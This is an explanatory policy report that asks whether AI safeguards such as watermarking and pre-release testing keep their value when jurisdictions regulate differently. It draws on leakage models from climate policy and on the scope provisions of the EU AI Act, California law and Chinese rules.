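# Whether AI safeguards adopted by a few jurisdictions keep their value when rules elsewhere differ

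## Background: safeguards, differing rules and the dispute over them

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has required companies that offer generative AI there to mark the text their systems produce, so that software can recognise it as machine-made. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded by marking text from its new models worldwide, as it described in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, turned marks on by default only for users in the EU, as Abu-Fadel reported in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026).

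The EU's marking duty is a *unilateral safeguard*, a protective rule that one or a few jurisdictions adopt without agreement from the rest. AI systems and their outputs cross borders easily. A reader in Ohio who comes across a machine-written product review cannot rely on EU law, and whether the review carries a mark may depend on which company's model wrote it. Similarly, untested models from abroad can still reach the citizens of a country that requires safety tests before release. The value of a unilateral safeguard when other jurisdictions require less, or something different, matters to legislators deciding whether to pass it and to anyone deciding whether to rely on it.

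### Watermarks, metadata and tests

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in AI-generated text, images, audio or video that a detector can find. In text, the pattern is in the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would fit about equally well. Anthropic's example is a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The model normally uses a random number to choose between them, but with a watermark the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can check a long enough passage for the pattern. OpenAI, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), calls text watermarking and its detection early technologies with significant limitations.

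*Provenance metadata* is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. The main standard is C2PA, which AI companies, camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use. The metadata can hold far more information than a watermark, but it is easily lost. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), people can strip it deliberately, and it can disappear when the file is uploaded, converted to another format or captured in a screenshot. A watermark in the image itself is more likely to survive these changes, so OpenAI adds both to the images its tools generate. Neither method helps with images from a developer that adds no marks.

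*Pre-release testing* means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. Testers might check whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it misleads the people supervising it. Testing protects people only if the developer or a regulator acts on a bad result, such as by delaying the release or restricting what the model will do.

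In September 2026 a group of governments led by Finland and Norway called for mandatory tests before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards for the most advanced models. The call is not legally binding. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, counts more than 30 countries as signatories and describes the coalition as mostly European. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, count 20 governments plus the EU.

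Both kinds of safeguard work less well for an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download and run. The developer no longer controls the downloaded copies. Anyone who runs a copy controls the step at which the model picks its words, and can leave out the watermark. If a test finds a danger after release, no regulator can recall every copy.

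### What it means for rules to differ

*Regulatory fragmentation* occurs when jurisdictions impose different or conflicting rules on the same product. If one country requires ten tests and another requires five of the same ten, the rules differ, but a developer can satisfy both by running all ten. If one country required a mark that identifies the user and another prohibited it, the rules would conflict. No single version of the product would be legal in both countries, so the developer would have to build two or give up a market.

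*Regulatory arbitrage* is arranging where or how a product is developed, released or sold so that a weaker rule applies. Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University) compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. The merchants broke no law, and developers who do this usually do not either.

*Harmonisation* means making the rules of several jurisdictions the same or compatible. It doesn't require a world regulator, which Marwala thinks is unlikely to emerge because governments regard AI as too important to hand over. *Mutual recognition* is a more modest arrangement in which one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or approvals as its own. Marwala favours this for core safety standards, so that a system certified in one country would not need a second certificate in another.

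### The rules as of December 2026

The EU has a single broad statute, the AI Act, in force since 2024. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) reports that the Act bans some uses of AI, requires openness about AI-generated content and, from late 2027, will impose duties such as activity logs on high-risk systems, including software that sorts job applications. Companies that ignore the Act risk large fines or bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, loosened the Act by delaying some duties and simplifying others for smaller organisations, but also extended the bans to sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

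The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In 2025 the Trump administration rolled back most of its predecessor's safety rules and the states became the main regulators, according to the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026). That December the White House issued an order aimed at limiting differences between state rules in favour of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025) explains.

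State law has moved in both directions. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI statute in 2024, then replaced it with a narrower one, a change Chee links to industry complaints and federal pressure. California's law on marking AI-generated content took effect on the same day as the EU's marking duty, and CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, calls the two "very similar".

China has no single AI law either, but it has many binding rules. Services that the authorities think could shape public opinion must register before launch, and AI-generated content must carry a clear label.

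South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires AI-generated content to be labeled and "high-impact" systems to have risk management and human oversight. It leaves much of the detail to secondary rules and guidelines, and Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) describes this as the Act's weakness.

According to a Morgan Lewis survey, India had AI guidelines but no AI-specific law at the end of 2025, and was considering legislation to accompany its 2023 data protection act.

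The United Kingdom decided in a 2023 white paper to leave AI to its existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, instead of writing a general AI law. In September 2026 it announced a much narrower law that would require apps and devices to block nude imagery for child users.

Jurisdictions outside the EU often have their own, different rules on marking AI-generated content. California, China and South Korea all require some kind of mark or label, but not all the same kind. A hidden watermark that satisfies a duty to mark text in a machine-readable way may not satisfy a duty to label it clearly for human readers.

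The rules also keep changing. Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository of policy changes affecting the digital economy, monitors the G20 countries daily. Buza and Yönt Gökcen report that its records for September 2026 alone include an Italian decree on liability under the AI Act, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and a statement on AI by the G20's innovation ministers.

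The number of rules is only loosely related to how much they conflict. If ten countries passed the same labelling law, they would add very little to a developer's work, but two incompatible laws could force it to build a separate product. Some rules are also voluntary. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026), which compares 14 jurisdictions, separates those with binding AI rules from those that rely only on voluntary frameworks. Binding and voluntary rules often exist in the same jurisdiction. For example, the EU's marking duty is law, but the code of practice that spells out how to meet it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

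*Global AI Law and Policy Tracker highlights and takeaways*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats the passage of the AI Act in 2024 as the high point of AI regulation, after which governments began to moderate their limits on AI in the name of competition and innovation. The Digital Omnibus and Colorado's retreat fit that description, though South Korea's act fits it less well.

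### Leakage or pull

People who look at this patchwork draw opposite conclusions about a safeguard that only a few places adopt.

One view is that a safeguard adopted by only a few jurisdictions mostly moves activity elsewhere and burdens those who comply. Marwala argues that a developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome can do the work in a country with fewer restrictions. Avoiding safety rules then becomes a competitive advantage, and the world risks a race to the bottom, in which governments loosen their rules to keep or attract the industry. *Leakage* is the part of a safeguard's effect that is lost because activity moves to systems or places outside the rule.

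Compliance costs fall unevenly on the firms that stay in a strict market. A multinational can pay lawyers to follow dozens of regimes, but a startup usually can't, so a rule aimed at powerful companies may protect them from competition. Völkerrechtsblog makes the same point about mid-sized companies, which must either serve fewer countries or accept the legal risk. It also describes a form of arbitrage in which a company operates from a permissive jurisdiction but still reaches customers in a restrictive one through intermediaries.

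This evidence is thin. Marwala names no developer that has moved. The enforcement cases in the Völkerrechtsblog post concern personal data, such as a €290 million Dutch penalty against Uber for sending drivers' data to the United States, and they are little help in predicting what AI developers do when faced with a test or a marking duty. The reasoning still deserves to be taken seriously because it assumes only that developers care about costs and that some other place is cheaper.

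The opposite conclusion is that a large market can lead developers to meet its standard even outside that market. If the rule applies to anyone who sells in the territory, wherever their offices are, a developer can't avoid it by moving its laboratory. It has to comply there or give up its customers. If making a second version of the product is more trouble than it is worth, the developer will comply everywhere, and people in countries with no such rule will get the safeguard too. Their governments may later find it easy to legislate, since the companies already meet the standard.

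The spread of EU rules by these routes is called the Brussels effect, and Ifri (2025), a French research institute, asked whether the AI Act would produce a new one. The EU plainly hopes it will. The European Commission, which proposed the law, says on its *AI Act* page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". This is a statement of ambition, not evidence of how developers have behaved.

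Both sides expect developers to follow their commercial interest and accept that compliance costs money. They disagree about how much it would cost a developer to escape a rule and how much the developer would lose by doing so. The answer may differ between safeguards. A developer can switch a watermark on for only some users, but what it learns from testing a model for one market applies to that model wherever it is sold.

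Two more terms help describe what each side should expect to see. *Splitting* means keeping one version of a product for the regulated market and another for everywhere else. *Withholding* means not offering the product in the regulated market, or offering it there later.

| Where to look | If leakage dominates | If the market's pull dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Developers split their products or withhold them | Developers apply the safeguard everywhere |
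| Location of development | Work moves to places with weaker rules | Work stays put, since moving does not lift the duty |
| Smaller firms | Many leave the regulated market | Most stay and meet the standard |
| Other governments | They hold back or loosen their own rules | They adopt similar rules |
| The harm itself | It continues through systems outside the rule | It falls, including in places with no rule |

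Some real cases will be hard to classify. The two marking decisions of 2026 already fall into different categories, and Anthropic's is a weaker example of pull than it looks, because the company marks text worldwide for lack of a durable way to limit the marks to one region. Timing also makes classification difficult. In December 2026 the EU's marking duty was four months old, and a developer that had not reacted by then might have been complying, waiting to see how strictly the EU would enforce the rule, or working on a way to split its product.

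A safeguard can still work when a developer splits its product, offering the protected version only where the rules require it. A version made only for Europeans can protect Europeans if the harm arises where people use the product. But if the harm travels, as a forged document or a computer virus does, the unprotected version sold next door may undo most of the benefit. Judging a safeguard therefore starts with its value: what harm it prevents, for whom, and whether the same harm could arrive by another path. The next step is to establish its reach, meaning which developers and systems the rule binds. After that, it is possible to assess whether a developer's response does any damage, whether the developer complies, splits the product, withholds it or moves away. The responses of rivals and foreign governments come next, because they depend partly on what the regulated developers do. The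 last step is to consider a remedy. Common rules take years to negotiate and may settle at a lower standard than the one already in place, so the case for them depends on how large a gap the earlier steps have revealed.

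## Working out what a safeguard protects and how harm gets past it

Suppose one country passes three rules. Chatbots must tell users that they are chatbots, developers must publish the results of their safety tests, and nobody may release a model that would help a user carry out a biological attack. No other country adopts them. A critic could say that all three rules have lost value, but would mean something different for each rule.

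### What there is to lose

The rule that people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot protects the person in the conversation. A customer in Copenhagen who writes to her bank knows that a machine is answering, whatever the law is in Brazil. Her protection fails only when she uses a service that ignores the rule. The safeguard's value therefore depends on how many of the services people use in a country that has the rule comply with it, and hardly at all on how many other countries lack a similar one.

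One person can use a published test result without leaving less for anyone else. Economists call something a *public good* if it has this property and it is also hard to stop people from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that much of the knowledge produced by safety research is a public good. If testers in one country find that a model will explain how to shut down a power grid, every government whose citizens use the model can act on the finding, including governments that would never have paid for the test. Lax rules elsewhere don't make the finding less useful, and it may be more useful if nobody else is testing.

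A test result loses value if it stays secret, or if the developer sells a different version of the model abroad. Blomquist and colleagues take the risk of secrecy seriously, because techniques that make models safer often make them more capable too, and governments may want to keep those techniques from rivals. They also expect developers and governments to do too little safety work, since whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit.

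Of the three rules, the one on biological attacks is the most exposed to weak rules abroad. A pathogen released abroad can reach Copenhagen, so the rule protects people there only to the extent that attackers anywhere can't get the same help from another model. In the worst case, weak rules abroad reduce that protection to almost nothing.

Some safeguards offer more than one of these benefits and can lose one while keeping another. A test in a single country may fail to keep a dangerous model off the world market and still show everyone that it is dangerous. A watermark also gives information, but how much a reader can conclude from a missing mark depends on how many systems add one.

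### Leakage in climate policy

Climate economists have studied the cross-border version of this problem closely. If a country charges its steelworks for their carbon emissions, steel production may move abroad, where the emissions warm the planet just as much. The United Nations' climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 27 tonnes as a result, leakage is 27% and global emissions fall by 73 tonnes.

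That 27% is also about the average that economic models predict. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of schemes that make companies hold a tradable permit for each tonne they emit. In the 25 modelling studies that gave comparable rates, predicted leakage averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means emissions elsewhere also fell, for instance because cleaner technology spread.

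Some of that spread comes from the choice of model. Models of the whole economy gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models did. Predicted leakage was also nearly five points lower for each extra tenth of world emissions that a scheme covered. One study in the review calculated that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

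Studies of what companies actually did suggest a milder effect, at least for trade. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade. This may be partly because the EU initially gave vulnerable industries many of their permits free, so they had little cost to avoid. But four studies together showed firms making new investments in places outside the schemes. *The impact of climate legislation on trade-related carbon emissions, 1997–2017* also reports no evidence of leakage, and suggests that the long-run rate in high-income countries may have been negative.

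Two papers with more detailed data do find leakage through trade. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, an OECD working paper, used data on aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries. It roughly estimates that trade offset about 13% of the domestic emissions cuts from higher carbon prices. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms’ Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, tracked the imports of French manufacturers, using products not covered by the EU's carbon market as a comparison group. For the average manufacturer, the share of imports of carbon-regulated products that came from outside the EU rose from 29.7% to 34%. The shift became statistically significant only from 2013, eight years after the carbon market opened, as the policy grew stricter. A lack of leakage in a rule's early years may therefore only mean that the rule is not yet strict enough to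 cause it.

Carbon leakage seems to be real, but it is usually partial and can be slow to appear. Applying the percentages to AI would be a mistake for several reasons.

AI harms often differ from carbon dioxide emissions, where each tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from and the tonnes add up. A thousand misleading chatbot conversations in one country may not affect people in the next, while a single successful biological attack could hurt everyone.

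AI users can also move much more easily than a steelmaker can. A new steelworks takes years to build, but a fraudster whose chatbot refuses to help can switch to another in a minute, which suggests higher leakage than in the carbon studies. But a carbon permit scheme applies to factories inside the territory, whereas an AI rule may apply to anyone who sells there, which suggests lower leakage.

Harm from AI is also harder to measure. The OECD paper could draw on satellite observations of individual plants, but nobody has a comparable count of how many frauds each AI model was used to commit. Paz (2025) warns in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that AI rules can push harm towards places with weaker monitoring, so that it appears to fall in the regulated area while rising elsewhere. Paz offers no data, but the argument is reasonable and applies to any regulator that measures only the companies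 it regulates.

### How much harm a safeguard removes

A simple formula separates the ways in which a safeguard can fall short:

net reduction = *s* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

Here *s* is the share of the harmful activity that takes place on covered systems, *e* is the fraction of that activity that the safeguard stops, and *d* is the fraction of the stopped activity that moves to uncovered systems. If the activity is as harmful after it moves as it was before, *d* is what climate economists call the leakage rate.

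As an example with invented numbers, suppose a rule makes chatbots refuse to write scam messages. Criminals send 1,000 AI-written scams a day, 800 of them from chatbots the rule covers, so *s* is 0.8. The refusals stop 60% of those 800 (*e* = 0.6), or 480 messages. If a quarter of the blocked messages reappear through other chatbots (*d* = 0.25), the rule removes 360 scams a day, a net reduction of 0.36.

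Suppose the scammers are more persistent and *d* is 0.9. The covered chatbots refuse as often as before, and their developers can still truthfully report 480 blocked messages a day. But 432 of those messages go out anyway, so the net reduction is 0.048, or 48 scams in 1,000.

With leakage that high, making the safeguard stricter achieves little. If the chatbots blocked 90% of scam requests instead of 60%, the net reduction would rise only to 0.072. Lowering *d* from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise it to 0.24, even if the chatbots still blocked only 60%. A legislator with limited political capital should therefore find out which of the three numbers most limits the reduction before asking for a tougher standard.

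On the more hopeful view of unilateral rules, developers also apply the safeguard to customers outside the territory, so harm falls there too and *d* is negative. If *d* is −0.25, the scam rule would stop 600 messages in total, 480 of them on covered systems. *d* can also exceed 1 if the activity does more damage where it moves, for example because the uncovered chatbot writes more convincing scams.

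No one has measured all three numbers for an AI safeguard, but a good measurement exists for another online rule. Since 2023, 25 US states have required adult websites to check that visitors are over 18. Pornhub, the largest such site, blocked all visitors from most of those states, while two of its main competitors ignored the laws. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users to compare people in states Pornhub had blocked with people in other states.

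Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top 25 adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. About 30 continued on the restricted sites because users hid their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Ten moved from restricted to unrestricted sites, and ten stopped. In the formula's terms, *s* was about 0.5, *e* about 0.4 (20 of the 50 hours on restricted sites) and *d* about 0.5 (10 of those 20). The net reduction was 0.10.

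The laws formally covered the sites that ignored them, so *s* has to mean the share of activity on systems that comply in practice. Little of the loss was leakage, since only ten of the ninety hours that survived had moved to another site. Sites that ignored the law and users who evaded it mattered much more. The AI equivalents would be a developer that never adds the required watermark and a user who gets around a chatbot's refusal, neither of whom has to move elsewhere.

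Time on Pornhub alone fell by 54%, so a regulator tracking only the best-known company would have thought the laws were very successful. Lang, Listyg, Ross and colleagues, in *Age verification and public adaptation*, found a similar pattern in Google searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site had fallen by 51%, while searches for a noncompliant site had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%.

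These results are a limited guide even to age checks. The panel consisted of adults, although the laws are meant for children, and it did not capture private browsing. The results do show that people will go around an online rule when a close substitute is easy to reach, but not how many would do so to avoid an AI watermark, which most readers would never notice.

### When the weakest effort decides the outcome

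The formula counts harm in units of about equal severity. That works for scams, but it works badly if a single failure can do enormous damage, because then it matters whose efforts determine whether the failure happens.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which separate efforts can combine into a public good, which economists call total effort (or the sum), weakest link and best shot. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the defence of a city. In the total-effort case, the strength of the wall depends on the builders' combined work. In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height, and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point. In the best-shot case, there are several walls, one inside another, and only the highest matters.

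The total-effort, best-shot and weakest-link cases have very different consequences for anyone acting alone. In Varian's model of total effort, the builder with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and the others benefit. This is unfair, but the city wall still gets built. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, the builder with the least to gain relative to cost determines the wall's effective height, and extra work by anyone else is wasted. Adding builders makes things worse, since each newcomer may be the one with the least to gain.

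One experiment is somewhat reassuring. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had volunteers play out all three cases. As theory predicted, people relied on others' efforts least in the weakest-link case and most in the best-shot case. A person who knows that her own slackness will reduce everyone's protection has a reason to do her part, but only if she wants that protection. A developer that expects other people to bear most of the damage has much less reason to do its part.

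Blomquist and colleagues apply the three cases to AI. They class shared standards for assessing safety as total effort, and warn of "regulatory flight" if too few countries take part. They class basic safety and monitoring wherever anyone develops or uses AI as weakest link, because an unsafe system in one place could endanger everyone. They class research breakthroughs, such as better ways to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, as best shot. A single country can fund a breakthrough and the whole world can use it, so differing rules are no obstacle.

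The weakest-link label fits an attacker who tries one model after another until one helps. Only the least guarded model matters to this attacker, and *d* is close to 1. Even then, if the unguarded models are less capable, a safeguard on the best models has some value until the others catch up, because the attacker gets worse help.

When the danger is that a developer accidentally loses control of its own model, each developer adds its own chance of disaster, so making any one of them safer reduces the total risk. Nobody is searching for the weakest safeguard to exploit. This is much closer to the total-effort case, and a unilateral safeguard is more likely to keep its value, provided that other developers don't become more reckless in response.

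### Five developers

To see how much more reckless they would have to be, suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Assume also that the risks are independent, so a failure at one developer doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. The chance that all five avoid catastrophe is then 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%.

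| What happens | Risk at each of the two covered developers | Risk at each of the other three | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| The safeguard halves the risk at two | 1% | 2% | 7.8% |
| The other three take more risk | 1% | 3% | 10.5% |
| Break-even | 1% | 2.66% | 9.6% |
| The safeguard works perfectly at two | 0% | 2% | 5.9% |
| All five learn from a published test | 1.5% | 1.5% | 7.3% |

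A rule that halves the risk at two of the five developers, from 2% to 1% each, lowers the total from 9.6% to 7.8%. The gain shrinks if the other three respond by taking more risk, perhaps because they see a chance to overtake competitors that have slowed down. It disappears if their risk rises to about 2.7% each, and at 3% each the total is 10.5%, higher than with no rule. With probabilities this small the risks nearly add up, so the rule removes about one percentage point at each of two developers, and the other three cancel that by adding about two-thirds of a point each.

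Even a perfect safeguard at two developers leaves a 5.9% chance of catastrophe from the others. If a published test result helps all five developers cut their risk by a quarter, the total risk falls to 7.3% (last row), slightly lower than if the risk were halved at two of them. A jurisdiction that covers few developers may therefore do more good by publishing what its tests find than by tightening the standard for those it covers.

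In the example, every developer is equally dangerous, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that the two covered developers have the most powerful models and a 4% risk each, while the other three have a 0.6% risk each. The total risk starts at almost the same level, 9.5%, but halving the risk at the two covered developers now reduces it to 5.7%. The benefit of covering two of the five developers therefore depends on which two are covered.

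The least secure assumption is that AI developers fail independently. They read the same research and may copy the same mistakes. In the extreme case, one hidden flaw would make all five fail together or not at all. The chance of catastrophe would then be 2% instead of 9.6%, but halving the risk at two developers would not lower it, because the other three would still fail. This would make the accident a weakest-link problem. It would help if someone found the flaw and told all five developers.

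### Questions to ask before reading any law

Anyone judging a safeguard can ask these questions before looking up which jurisdictions have legislated and how. Rough answers are enough to show which facts about the law will matter.

1. Who suffers the harm, and can a system that they never use cause it? If it can't, foreign rules matter little.
2. Are the people who cause the harm careless or determined? A student who forgets to disclose AI use probably won't change chatbots to avoid a label. A fraudster will.
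3. How much of the harmful activity takes place on systems whose developers will comply in practice?
4. On those systems, how much does the safeguard stop once people have had time to look for ways around it?
5. Does each additional safe developer reduce the danger, or does one unsafe developer leave it as high as before?
6. What will the safeguard reveal, and will people in other countries get to see it?
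7. If the harm moved, would anyone notice? A regulator needs figures for uncovered systems from before the rule took effect. Without them it will see the fall at home and have no way to tell how much of the harm has gone elsewhere.

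## Finding out whom the rule binds

How much harmful activity a safeguard covers depends first on the wording of the law. Two countries could pass identical testing requirements but bind different developers if one law applied to companies that build models in the country and the other to companies that sell them there.

### Five ways to attach a rule

A legislator has to connect the rule to something in the territory. There are five main options, and a developer would have to do something different to escape the rule under each.

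| What connects the developer to the territory | What the developer would have to change to escape |
|---|---|
| It develops the model there | Move development abroad. It can go on selling in the territory |
| It sells or offers the product there | Stop offering it there and give up the customers |
| Someone uses the output there | Leave the market and also stop customers elsewhere from sending output in |
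| Its users are there | Find out where users are and turn away those in the territory |
| Its computing hardware is there, or came from there | Train and run the model on other hardware |

A *market-access rule* binds anyone who sells or offers a product in a territory, wherever the seller is based. Rules about output reach further but are hard to apply, because a paragraph of text can pass between several people before it arrives in the territory, and the developer may never know that it did.

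Companies have also tried to use the location of their servers as a defence. When Google was sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it argued that the law did not apply because the relevant conduct had taken place in the cloud. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) recounts that the court let the case continue because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

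The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and a government with that kind of control could make safety tests a condition of supply. A developer could then avoid the tests only by finding another supplier. The EU uses the amount of computation for a different purpose, to decide which models its law covers, and it counts that computation wherever it takes place.

### The EU's scope article

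The EU AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as the trained network behind a chatbot, from an AI system, the finished product that people use. A *provider* develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system professionally. The first paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* lists whom the Act applies to:

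- (a) providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put systems into service there, wherever the providers are based
- (b) deployers in the EU
- (c) providers and deployers outside the EU, if someone uses their system's output in the EU
- (d) importers and distributors of AI systems
- (e) manufacturers that sell an AI system with their own product under their own name
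- (f) authorised representatives of providers from outside the EU
- (g) affected people in the EU

Clause (a) is a broad market-access rule. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) counts a model as placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU through an app, a cloud service or a download from a public repository, whether or not anyone pays. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

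Clause (c) could apply to almost anyone, since text and images cross borders easily. In July 2026 the Commission narrowed it for the Act's transparency duties. Incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider within the clause, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The Commission is stricter about deepfakes. A company abroad that posts one on the open internet may have to label it even if it did not intend it for a European audience, as Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) explains.

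Clause (c) also covers only systems, not models. The same is true of clause (d), as the law firm Freshfields points out, so a website that hosts model weights isn't a "distributor" of them under the Act. The developer that uploads the weights remains the provider.

Clause (f) gives regulators someone to contact. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there.

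Much of the rest of Article 2 lists exemptions. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, to people using AI in their private lives, or to systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts foreign public authorities that cooperate with the EU on law enforcement, provided they protect fundamental rights adequately. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI in some products that have their own EU safety laws. For AI in other such products, a paragraph added in 2026 lets the Commission limit duties where existing product law protects people at least as well. Privacy, consumer and labour law apply alongside the Act.

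The Act has two open-source exemptions. One exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or come under the transparency duties. A developer therefore cannot avoid the marking duty by making its image generator open source.

Open-source *models* are only partly exempt. Their providers do not have to write technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. They also lose it if the licence is not really open. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* lists some disqualifying terms, such as limiting the model to non-commercial use or charging a fee to anyone who has more than a certain number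 of users.

Paragraph 8, the exemption that matters most for pre-release testing, excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. But the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, and expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess the risks throughout that life. These providers may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

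The Commission had promised to clarify providers' obligations during development, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final guidelines. A developer that never brings its model to the EU has a strong argument that it has no obligations.

### California and China

California's laws use different tests for whom they bind. Its AI Transparency Act, which deals with marking, applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has over a million monthly visitors or users, according to ETO AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. Under that definition, the users need not be Californians. A developer could avoid the law by blocking access from California or by staying below the user threshold, whereas the EU's marking duty has no minimum number of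 users.

The California law also covers less material. A text generator can fall within the definition, but the duties apply only to images, video and audio, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes. Legislators are already considering changes.

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, instead regulates whoever "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A developer could leave California and still meet that definition, though a court might then have to decide whether the state had any power over it.

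Some of SB 53's duties depend on a later event, such as deployment. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. It does not have to publish that report for a model it trains but never deploys.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, apply to online services already subject to its rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI. The generative AI rules, issued in 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude developers that do not serve the public there. As with the EU's market-access rule, the laboratory's location does not determine whether these rules apply.

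China differs from the EU in how it treats the platforms that spread content. Völkerrechtsblog lists platform responsibility among the main features of the Chinese approach. In the EU, the Commission "strongly encourages" hosting services to preserve marks, but the marking duty does not bind them, so a service that strips a mark from an uploaded file does not break that duty.

### Obeying the letter of the rule

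A developer covered by a law may still find a lawful way to avoid most of its effect. Yew and colleagues call this *avoision*, conduct between avoidance and evasion that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They sort the ways of doing this under the AI Act into three groups.

A company can try to avoid being covered by the Act. It might add a human reviewer who nearly always accepts the software's advice, then argue that the product no longer has the "autonomy" in the Act's definition of an AI system. Or it might keep the AI outside the EU. For example, a bank's staff there could read an AI credit score and send only their own decision to an applicant in Lyon. The bank could then argue that nobody used the AI's output in the EU. That argument might fail because, according to the preamble, the Act covers foreign output to prevent circumvention.

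A company might also claim an exemption by describing commercial work as research, or by releasing a model as open source while withholding what others would need to use it. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan killing about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

A company that can't avoid the law altogether may still be able to move into a category with lighter duties. It could keep a model just below the computation threshold for systemic risk, or choose tests that make the model look less capable. Chrysler once did something similar when it imported a vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it would count as a light truck under environmental rules.

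Most of the evidence on avoision comes from other industries. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoision under the AI Act, which was still new, and that courts might rule out some of the strategies. The Commission's guidelines, published a month after the paper, made some of the strategies harder by setting out what counts as an open-source licence. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the computation threshold.

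Very little of this depends on differences between countries. The bank in the example relies on them, because it has to keep the AI somewhere the rule doesn't apply, and so does a developer that trains its model abroad to avoid EU copyright law. But the token human reviewer, the false research project and the model just below the threshold would work just as well under a single world law with the same definitions, exemptions and categories. An estimate of what a safeguard loses because other countries have weaker rules should leave these out. Better drafting could fix them, and so could independent assessments of whether companies have categorized their products correctly, which Yew and colleagues suggest the EU consider.

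### Developers that regulators cannot easily reach

A company that breaks the EU's marking duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is a serious threat to a company with European offices, bank accounts or customers, but much less of one to a company with none of these. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no office in the EU, €30.5 million, and Clearview called the decision unenforceable.

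Regulators can do more about companies and infrastructure inside their own territory. They can seek orders requiring app stores to remove a product or network operators to block it, and they can pursue local businesses that use it. China's 2023 rules provide for technical measures against foreign services that break them, which in practice can mean blocking. Blocking works better against a chatbot on a website than against model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

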